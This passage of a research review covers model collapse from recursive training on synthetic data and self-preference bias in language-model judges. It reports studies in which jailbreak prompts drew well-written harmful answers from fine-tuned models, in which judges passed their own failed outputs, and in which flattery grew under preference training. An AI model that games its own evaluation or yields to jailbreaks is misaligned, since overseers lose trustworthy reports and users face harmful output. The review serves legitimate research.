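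Having more data explains only part of the benefit of keeping old examples. If developers discard the old examples but generate a larger set each time, the error grows more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training rounds, but has no upper limit.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When newly generated text replaced the earlier data, each generation predicted unseen stories less well. By the eighth generation, a 125-million-parameter model was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the new text was added to the earlier data instead, predictions stayed as good or improved. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 made replacement more harmful. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows that keeping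 the starting data helps, but it can't show whether human writing has any special benefit.

This is strong evidence that training on model-written text need not eventually ruin a model, but weaker evidence that rare behaviour survives. In the group's experiment with images of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the decline, but later models still stopped producing details such as glasses. Briesch and colleagues also tried keeping all earlier data and adding more each time, including some new real expressions. Diversity still declined over 50 generations, although much more slowly.

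The regression result depends on random errors that partly cancel out, whereas a model that avoids complaints makes the same error every time. Suppose 1 per cent of users in the original human conversations are "no good" users, and nine model-written batches of the same size contain none. Those users then make up 0.1 per cent of the accumulated data. But the human examples remain in the data, so a developer who notices the problem can give them more weight.

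In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) extend the theory to groups of models that train on one another's outputs. They prove that errors stay under control if every model receives information from a reliable source, directly or through other models. A fixed model that learned from real data can serve as such a source. Baize, for instance, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, but ChatGPT wasn't then trained on Baize's, so there was no loop for errors to build up in.

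### Tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia

Social-media posts resemble user messages more closely than encyclopedia articles or children's stories do. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on two collections of tweets, two of Reddit posts and one of Wikipedia paragraphs, for 20 generations on each. Every generation started from one of four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers added each generation's output and new human-written text to a growing pool, from which they drew the next training set.

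In a general collection of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when one new post in 16 was model-written. Both fell further at one in eight and one in four, then levelled off when about half the new posts were model-written. This threshold didn't hold for every dataset. Tweets by senators lost little quality or diversity, and Wikipedia paragraphs did worst at intermediate mixtures, which the team attributes to an interaction between the models' biases and the human data.

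These results complicate the case for accumulation, since the human posts remained in the pool and new ones kept arriving. But each model trained on only 4,000 posts from the pool, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on all the accumulated data. The two studies also used different measures. Kovač and colleagues compared the meanings of the generated posts and had another language model rate their quality, so their results include changes that a test of prediction might miss.

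They then split four of the collections into 800 groups of similar posts and ran two chains on each. The chains tended to deteriorate more on groups with more varied wording and less on groups with higher-quality posts. When models trained on several kinds of text together, the posts they wrote for one site depended mostly on the human posts from that site. If the same is true of assistants, a large supply of human-written articles may not preserve the way people talk to a chatbot, and developers would need to keep real user messages.

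### Strong skills and weak ones

In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied iterative instruction tuning, in which a model repeatedly writes new training tasks for itself. Training began with human-written questions and verified answers. In each round, the current model wrote 500 more questions, GPT-5 mini supplied or checked the answers, and the researchers retrained the original model on all the data collected so far.

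Overall scores did not show that some skills improved while others declined. After Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on its accumulated questions, it improved at arithmetic problems about data and money, which it had already handled well, but became worse at algebra and at problems about time and scheduling, which it had found difficult. A model that writes its own training questions tends to produce more of the kind it can already answer.

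The estimates of individual skills are rough. The researchers inferred skills from patterns of right and wrong answers, using a statistical method from educational testing, but a language model decided which skills each question required and no expert checked its decisions. The overall scores are more reliable. The group tested five models on four sets of reasoning questions after five rounds of training. All five did slightly worse when the original human data was supplemented with 2,500 questions from Self-Instruct, the method behind Alpaca, even though the answers to those questions had been checked. Their scores were 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points lower than with the human data alone, but still above their starting point.

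Luo and colleagues' own method, KITE, looks for a model's weak skills, asks for questions about them and gives less likely words a better chance of appearing. It then keeps questions to which the model gives several plausible but different answers. KITE beat the human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points on average, and one model kept improving for nine rounds, though by less each time. Selecting data can thus counteract narrowing as well as cause it. But KITE had outside help with the answers from GPT-5 mini, which could check them because reasoning questions have correct answers. To check an answer to "Which train should I take?", it would also need to know about Ines's father.

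### Do attitudes grow stronger?

Repeated training might also exaggerate a model's attitudes. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for people. They then trained each new model on the previous model's answers to questions about personal dilemmas.

With supervised fine-tuning, the traits usually stayed the same or faded. Optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples but faded when it was trained on 26. When a trait became much stronger, the answers often became less coherent, and one model eventually replied almost entirely in emojis associated with luck.

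Under preference training, by contrast, traits often grew to an extreme when each round continued from the last model's weights. The newest model's answers counted as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this growth. The design assumes that users always prefer the newer answer, which pushes the model further from its starting point every round. Real users might object if the flattery became absurd.

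Most of the other experiments also restarted from an untrained or base model each time, so they may understate the effects of continuous updating. *SIGMA* (2026) therefore separates restarting from carrying the weights forward, and describes the latter as closer to practice.

### Loops within one conversation

Two models can also become repetitive during a single long conversation, without any further training. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, continue each other's text for 25 turns. Of the 50 conversations, 35 became repetitive. One began with train stations at night, moved to coffee shops and ended with a list of local places the speaker liked to visit. Neither model was given instructions or trained as an assistant, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often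 commercial chatbots would do this.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) instead had pairs of assistant models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both speakers were copies of one model, their conversations tended to end in a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. The researchers call these end points attractors, meaning states that a system tends to move towards. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which adopted habits such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Ko and Geiping also cite a "spiritual bliss" attractor that Anthropic found in 2025. In more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols.

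Even repeatedly rewording a sentence can lead a model into a loop. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence up to 50 times. When Qwen2.5 7B always chose the most likely token, it alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling produced more variety.

These loops differ from model collapse because the models' weights don't change and starting a new conversation removes the problem. They could contribute to collapse if a developer trained on the resulting transcripts. The danger is probably small for short conversations, such as the five exchanges in Suh and colleagues' training, but greater for long ones. A real user could interrupt a loop by changing the subject, whereas a copy of the assistant is likely to continue it.

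### Repeated training on self-chat

There is very little evidence about the case that matters most for dialogue data, in which a model writes both sides of many conversations, trains on them and then writes the next set. The training experiments above instead used articles, stories, posts or single questions and answers.

Self-chat might deteriorate differently, and less directly, because developers usually mask the user turns in training. Each round gives the model more practice as an assistant, which probably makes it worse at playing users. A more agreeable simulated user would create fewer situations in which the assistant has to recover from a mistake, so the next model would get even less practice at recovering. This is plausible, but testing it would require following several generations of models and comparing both sides of their conversations with real ones.

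Models trained partly on synthetic conversations, such as Kimi K2 and Solar Open, have performed well, though Suh and colleagues' human study is better evidence that such training can benefit users. Model-written conversations therefore don't necessarily make an assistant worse.

These cases don't refute model collapse, because none of them reproduces the closed loop that causes it. Suh and colleagues' simulator had learned from real users, and Kimi K2's training also included real programming problems. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) traces the published training data of three versions of Microsoft's Phi models and finds both human and synthetic text in each. In the paper's experiments, models training on one another's outputs can learn new things but also become more alike. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes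 keeping real human data in the training mix as the standard protection against collapse.

A model can also test well during early collapse. An assistant could score well with the simulated customers in Solar Open's test even if it can no longer handle the kinds of customers the simulator never imitates. A developer could check for this loss by keeping real conversations in which users complain, change their minds or give up out of the training data, and testing every new version on them. The developer would need enough of these conversations to measure behaviour that only one user in a hundred shows.

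## Self-preference: models that judge their own conversations

Filtering can narrow a dataset much faster than chance does. In self-chat, the filter is often a language model, sometimes the same one that wrote the conversations. Moonshot used a model to filter its tool conversations. ChatGPT ranked answers for Baize and scored the assistant trained on UltraChat. Mistakes in filtering and ranking end up in the training data, and mistakes in scoring affect which finished model the developer keeps.

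Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Suppose two models each draft a reply to Ines's "no good. anything direct?" and careful readers would find the drafts equally good. Over many such cases, an impartial judge would pick each model's draft half the time. If one of the models is the judge and picks its own draft 60 per cent of the time, the extra 10 percentage points are self-preference.

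Self-preference can matter even when a single model wrote all the candidates, if the bias comes from familiarity. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes judges as giving higher scores to text that resembles what they would be likely to write. Such a judge would keep the model's most typical conversations and drop the unusual ones, adding to the loss of rare content that resampling causes.

### Why a win rate isn't enough

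A model that usually prefers its own answers may simply write better ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two explanations with the formula used for preference data. If δ is the real difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and b is the judge's bias towards its own, then

P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

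An unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ), so the self-preference is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). With δ = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the judge picks its own answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for an unbiased judge, so bias accounts for only 9 points.

Nobody can observe δ directly, so Chen and colleagues used the majority view of three other models as a reference. In one comparison, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3 per cent of the time. The reference judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5 per cent of the time, so Qwen did not favour itself by this measure. Llama did, because although it split the wins evenly, it gave itself 4.5 points more than the reference judges did.

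### Self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then compared their own summaries with those by people and by the other models. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because the judges often changed their choice when the order changed. GPT-4 did so in 25 per cent of cases and Llama 2 in 89 per cent. GPT-4o showed a similar position bias in PRISM-X.

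The judges disproportionately favoured their own summaries. The researchers had no human ratings of each pair, but they could compare how often each model chose its own work. If both models were impartial and GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 would choose its own 30 per cent of the time. The models' actual rates added up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one of them was biased.

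GPT-4 could pick out its own summary from a pair 73.5 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90 per cent after fine-tuning for the task. The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear. The same relationship held for models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. Judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries, so the training had not simply produced better ones. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

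### Measurements with a reference

Chen and colleagues tested their reference judges on 100 open-ended instructions. The judges gave one Llama model a win rate of 66 per cent and human annotators gave it 63 per cent, although the judges and annotators agreed on only 74 of the individual choices. Measured against the reference judges, small models were much more biased than large ones. When paired with Llama 3.1 70B, the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 favoured itself by 41.7 points and the 14-billion version by 2.1.

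They also fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on UltraChat. The resulting models favoured themselves by 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained on different data. Self-preference was probably lower because training on the same conversations made the two models write alike. They may not have become any fairer to human-written text, because both had learned to write like ChatGPT.

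Chen and colleagues didn't test dialogue. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did, using simulated medical consultations. Eight models played the doctor in 200 teaching cases, with a ninth model as the patient, and each of the eight then ranked all the doctors without knowing which model was which. The measure of bias keeps the conversation fixed and compares its judges:

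bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the doctor's own model.

The model that played the doctor ranked the conversation 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than the other judges did, depending on how much of it the judges saw. For single answers to 620 questions from practising doctors, the difference was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. These figures slightly overstate each judge's bias. About an eighth of the difference arises because a judge that moves its own conversation up also pushes the other seven down.

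Judges can favour their own outputs even when given strict criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges yes-or-no requirements that software could check, such as whether a text contained no commas. When an output failed a requirement, some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to pass it if it was their own than if it came from an unrelated model. In a programming test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed outputs, although such mistakes were rare, as 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct. On a medical chat test with more subjective requirements, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100.

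Some judges favour other answers over their own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of answers that two other models had scored almost equally. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer regardless of the order in which the pair was shown, then subtracted how often it chose a comparable answer it hadn't written. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. The results ranged from 31 points in its own favour for LongCat-Flash-Chat to 23 points against itself for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

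Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, found a similar spread when they compared judges' self-ratings with the ratings they received from other judges. GPT-4o rated itself 38 per cent lower than the others did, while GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90 per cent higher. The researchers warn that if most judges share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, their consensus will contain it too. The same is true of any reference standard made up of models.

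### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour another model that was trained on its output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two base models on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the fine-tuned models against one another.

For each student, they compared the win rate from its own teacher, W_own, with the win rate from the rival's teacher, W_rival:

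excess = (W_own − A) / A, where A = (W_own + W_rival) / 2.

The preference leakage score is the average excess for the two students in a pair. If each teacher gave its own student 62 per cent of the wins and the rival teacher gave that student 38 per cent, the score would be 24 per cent, which is close to the measured score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral 7B students. With the same students, Li and colleagues varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

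| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row matters for repeated training because the judge's preference remained almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model. The score also rose with the share of the judge's text in the training data, and no share was clearly safe. When the judge supplied only preferences between responses for DPO, the score was 5.2 per cent. But the effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

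The judges recognised their students' text no more reliably than chance, and sometimes less. A small classifier trained to tell three students' responses apart was right 82.4 per cent of the time, so the teachers had left detectable traces. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, one pair's score fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Judges therefore seem to respond to familiar style without identifying its source, and hiding the models' names wouldn't prevent this.

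Leakage may also have affected the UltraChat team's evaluation, in which ChatGPT was the judge. It could have raised the scores of Vicuna, Baize and the team's own assistant, which were all trained on ChatGPT's output, but not the score of the model trained on OpenAssistant's volunteer conversations.

### Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets

If a judge's preferences come partly from its training data, different data might change them. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on three sets of answers to the same general questions. People wrote the original set, a Llama model wrote the single-source set, and Llama and three models from other families each wrote part of the multi-source set. They repeated this with small, medium and large source models.

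**Diversity.** The model-written answers were about three times as long as the human ones but less varied in wording. Some of this difference carried over to models fine-tuned on them. Measured with the original 8-billion-parameter Llama, that model's own answers were very predictable, with a perplexity of 1.30. Perplexity was 1.26 for answers from the version trained on single-source data, 1.38 with multi-source data and 2.68 with human data. Less predictable text isn't necessarily better, but the multi-source models were also better than the single-source ones at predicting answers that people had written. Mixing sources restored some of the diversity lost in single-source training, though the experiment covers only one round of training.

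To test safety, the researchers then sent the models harmful requests, with and without "jailbreak" instructions meant to bypass their safeguards. Fine-tuning on any of the data weakened the safeguards. Models trained on human answers often gave harmful responses of poor quality, while those trained on synthetic answers more often gave harmful responses that were well written and so easier to act on. Mixing sources didn't reliably help. The 70-billion-parameter model gave fewer of these well-written harmful responses when its single source was a medium-sized model rather than a small one, but when it had several sources, it gave more as the source models got larger. Llama 3.1 70B, which is from the same family as the models tested, scored both harm and quality.

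The fine-tuned models judged pairs of summaries of 100 news articles. The bias score is the average preference for Llama's summaries minus the average preference for all other summaries.

| Judge's fine-tuning data | 8-billion judge | 70-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| Single-source | 0.193 | 0.122–0.179 |
| Multi-source | 0.159 | 0.115–0.126 |
| Human | −0.013 | 0.060 |

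Human data reduced the bias most in both judges. Schaffelder and Gatt say that it eliminated the bias, but the smaller judge chose summaries from every source about half the time, so it may also have lost its ability to judge summaries. The larger judge is better evidence, since it still strongly preferred model-written summaries to human ones and so wasn't choosing at random.

The score also doesn't account for quality, so part of the original 0.258 may reflect better summaries. The "own" summaries came from the original Llama models, not the fine-tuned ones. A judge trained on human answers no longer writes like the original Llama, so it may have stopped favouring its old style but still favour its new one. In a self-chat pipeline, the retrained model would judge text in its new style. Both the training data and the test used single responses, so the results may not carry over to dialogue.

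### How much of it is guesswork?

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that even studies with a reference have greatly overestimated self-preference. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, so if it picks its own wrong solution, it may only be guessing.

Their control replaces the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer by another model, and checks whether the judge picks that one as readily. The self-preference is

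Δ = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer).

On one set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0 per cent chance of winning, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 32.9 per cent chance, 4.7 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

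After this correction, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons, which included repeats of four earlier studies. The results of Panickssery and colleagues held up especially poorly, with GPT-4 less likely to pick its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. More of the bias remained on open-ended tasks, and Roytburg and colleagues don't dispute that it exists. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) is compatible with this view. It finds that strong models' preference for their own answers is often correct, and that harmful self-preference persists where the judge does badly on the task itself.

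The correction has limits. On open-ended tasks, other models decided which answers were inferior. If the substitute answer came from a relative of the judge, the subtraction would also remove any preference for the family's style. Guesswork also poorly explains the result on doctors' questions. A judge that ranked at random would place a strong model's answers too low and a weak model's too high, but all eight of Ansari and colleagues' judges placed their own answers higher than the other judges did.

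The distinction matters for training data. A judge that guesses will keep some bad conversations, but it won't steadily favour those of one model.

### Telling the judge whose work it is

Because written answers always carry some style, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested self-preference without any writing in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200 as ingredients for a story, and did this 30 times. They then rated their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. This difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

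They then added a label, either "your own selection" or "another language model", which was sometimes false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points compared with the other label, regardless of the selection's true source. All ten judges showed the effect.

Other experiments with labels gave mixed results. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the names on summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 changed their preferences to follow the names on one collection of articles. The swap had no clear effect on the other collection or with Llama 2. Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the models' names weakened self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places. A model's name also carries a reputation, which may be why it has a different effect from the label "your own".

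Developers can easily leave such labels out, but chat formats may supply one anyway. If a developer asks a model to rate its own reply in the same conversation, the reply is already marked as the assistant's turn.

### An illustration of repeated selection

Small preferences can add up if each round of selection determines the next round's candidates. In this invented illustration, half the candidate conversations come from the judge's own model and half from other sources, and all are equally good. The judge's odds of keeping its own model's conversations are 1.5 times its odds of keeping the others. If p is the model's share of the candidates, its share of what the judge keeps is

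p′ = 1.5p / (1.5p + 1 − p).

The next round's candidates have the same mix as the conversations just kept, so the ratio of the model's own conversations to others grows by half each round, from 1 to 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.375.

| Round | Odds of 1.5 to 1 | Odds of 1.05 to 1 | Odds of 1.5 to 1, with half of later candidates from a fresh, even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 60% |
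| 2 | 69% | 52% | 65% |
| 3 | 77% | 54% | 67% |

The middle column assumes that only a tenth of the excess is genuine, roughly the proportion that remained after Roytburg and colleagues' correction. The share then grows slowly, but it still doesn't stop growing. In the last column, half of the candidates after the first round come from a fresh, even mix, and the share levels off at about 69 per cent. If the developer started from an even mix every round, the share would never exceed 60 per cent.

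The loop would run in reverse for a judge that favours other models' answers, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Yang and colleagues' test. In every case, the illustration assumes that retraining doesn't change the judge's bias, which may not be true.

### What would break the loop

The most direct remedy is to use an unrelated judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests reserving one model family for evaluation only, but cautions that models trained on overlapping text may still share preferences. Another option is a panel of judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

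Changing the judge's instructions has had uneven results. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, which reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average. Li and colleagues measured how far GPT-4's judging errors favoured models trained on related data. Changing the prompt left the imbalance at about 18 points. Adjusting the scores afterwards, using a separate set of examples, reduced it to 7.3.

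Checks that don't depend on a model's judgment can avoid self-preference. Software can test the outcome of a booking regardless of who wrote the conversation, as in APIGen-MT, and new human ratings can correct a model judge, as at Reflection AI. Both approaches have limits, since software can't tell whether a user found a reply considerate and human ratings have their own biases.

It is not yet known whether the loop occurs in conversation data. Ansari and colleagues found the bias the loop requires in simulated consultations, but they didn't train new models on the conversations that the judges preferred. Li and colleagues did train successive models, and the judge's preference persisted, but they used single answers rather than conversations, and the judge didn't select the training data. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in systems that improve themselves, but they tested only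 the judging.

Ansari and colleagues' judges also scored only the doctor's messages, and the same outside model wrote all the patients' messages. In self-chat, the model acting as judge may have written the user turns as well as the assistant's. A judge that favours familiar writing might then give a higher score to a conversation with a courteous, orderly user than to one whose user types "no good", even when the assistant's replies are equally good.
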